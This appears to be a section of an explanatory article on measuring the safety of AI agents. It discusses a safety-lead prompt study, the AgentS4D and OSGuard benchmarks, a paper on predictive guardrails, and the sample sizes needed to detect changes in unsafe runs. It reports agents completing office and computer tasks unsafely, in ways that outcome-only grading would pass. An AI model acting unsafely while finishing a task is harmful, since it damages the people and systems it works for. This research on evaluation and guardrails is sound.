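| Opus 4.1 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| **All five** | +26.4 | +1.5 |

The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles, scored by how little misinformation it promoted. Given the reported standard deviations, about 30 runs per arm can detect a change of roughly 20 points on the sepsis task and 13 points on the recommender task for a single model, or 9 and 6 points when all five models are pooled. The large sepsis gains are well beyond chance, but the recommender result is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

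More runs of the same two tasks would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't show what a safety lead does on other jobs. For that question, the sample is only two tasks, and their results were very different.

On the sepsis task, teams with a lead more often tested the finished program on real data and fixed the failures they found. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that this testing and fixing accounts for 76% of the gain, but they caution that the estimate is not causal, because they randomized the prompts but not the testing and fixing. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help.

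### Counting success and conduct separately

The safety score alone doesn't show whether a team built a good program. A program can catch every case of sepsis by treating every patient, but it then costs $4,000 per patient. The goals conflict by design in this experiment, but agents can also complete ordinary tasks unsafely. In *AgentS4D* (2026), which tests agents that work with files and office tools, 97% of the 4,461 unsafe runs still completed their task, so a grader that checks only the finished work would pass nearly all of them. Of all completed runs, 71% were unsafe.

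A single score that combines task success and safety can hide what changed. *OSGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail that checks the actions of an agent operating a computer and can stop a run. The paper's reported percentages are consistent with 45 tasks. Without the guardrail, the agent reached the goal on all of them, 28 times safely and 17 times unsafely. With the guardrail, one unsafe run became a safe success, another unsafe run was stopped, and one previously safe success was stopped, so the number of safe successes stayed at 28.

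| What counts as a pass | Repairs | Regressions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reached the goal | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| The agent did nothing unsafe | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The combined score stayed at 62.2% even though there were two fewer unsafe runs and two fewer completed tasks, one of which the agent had completed unsafely. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much damage an unsafe run does. Differences this small could be due to chance.

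Text that warns an agent about risks can also move safety and task completion in opposite directions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents consult a model's forecast of what an action might lead to, which the agents could ignore. On a set of digital office workflows, GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score rose by 2.6 points while its task-completion score fell by 6.5. For Qwen3.5-27B, safety fell by 3.4 points and completion rose by 0.8. Average token use across four models more than doubled.

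Zhao and colleagues report only average scores for these comparisons, so readers can't tell how many tasks changed in each direction or how much of the change was chance. Terra's result is somewhat doubtful because the researchers' own check of how it used the forecasts recorded no safety improvements. Reporting repairs and regressions for each outcome, along with a comparison of identical arms, would help resolve the doubt.

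Detecting a change in conduct may also take a larger experiment than detecting a change in task success. If an agent acts unsafely in 2% of runs on every task and a new instruction halves that rate, detecting the improvement takes about 2,300 tasks, with each task run once per arm. An evaluation with a few hundred tasks could detect a moderate change in task success and still miss a doubling of unsafe runs from 1% to 2%.
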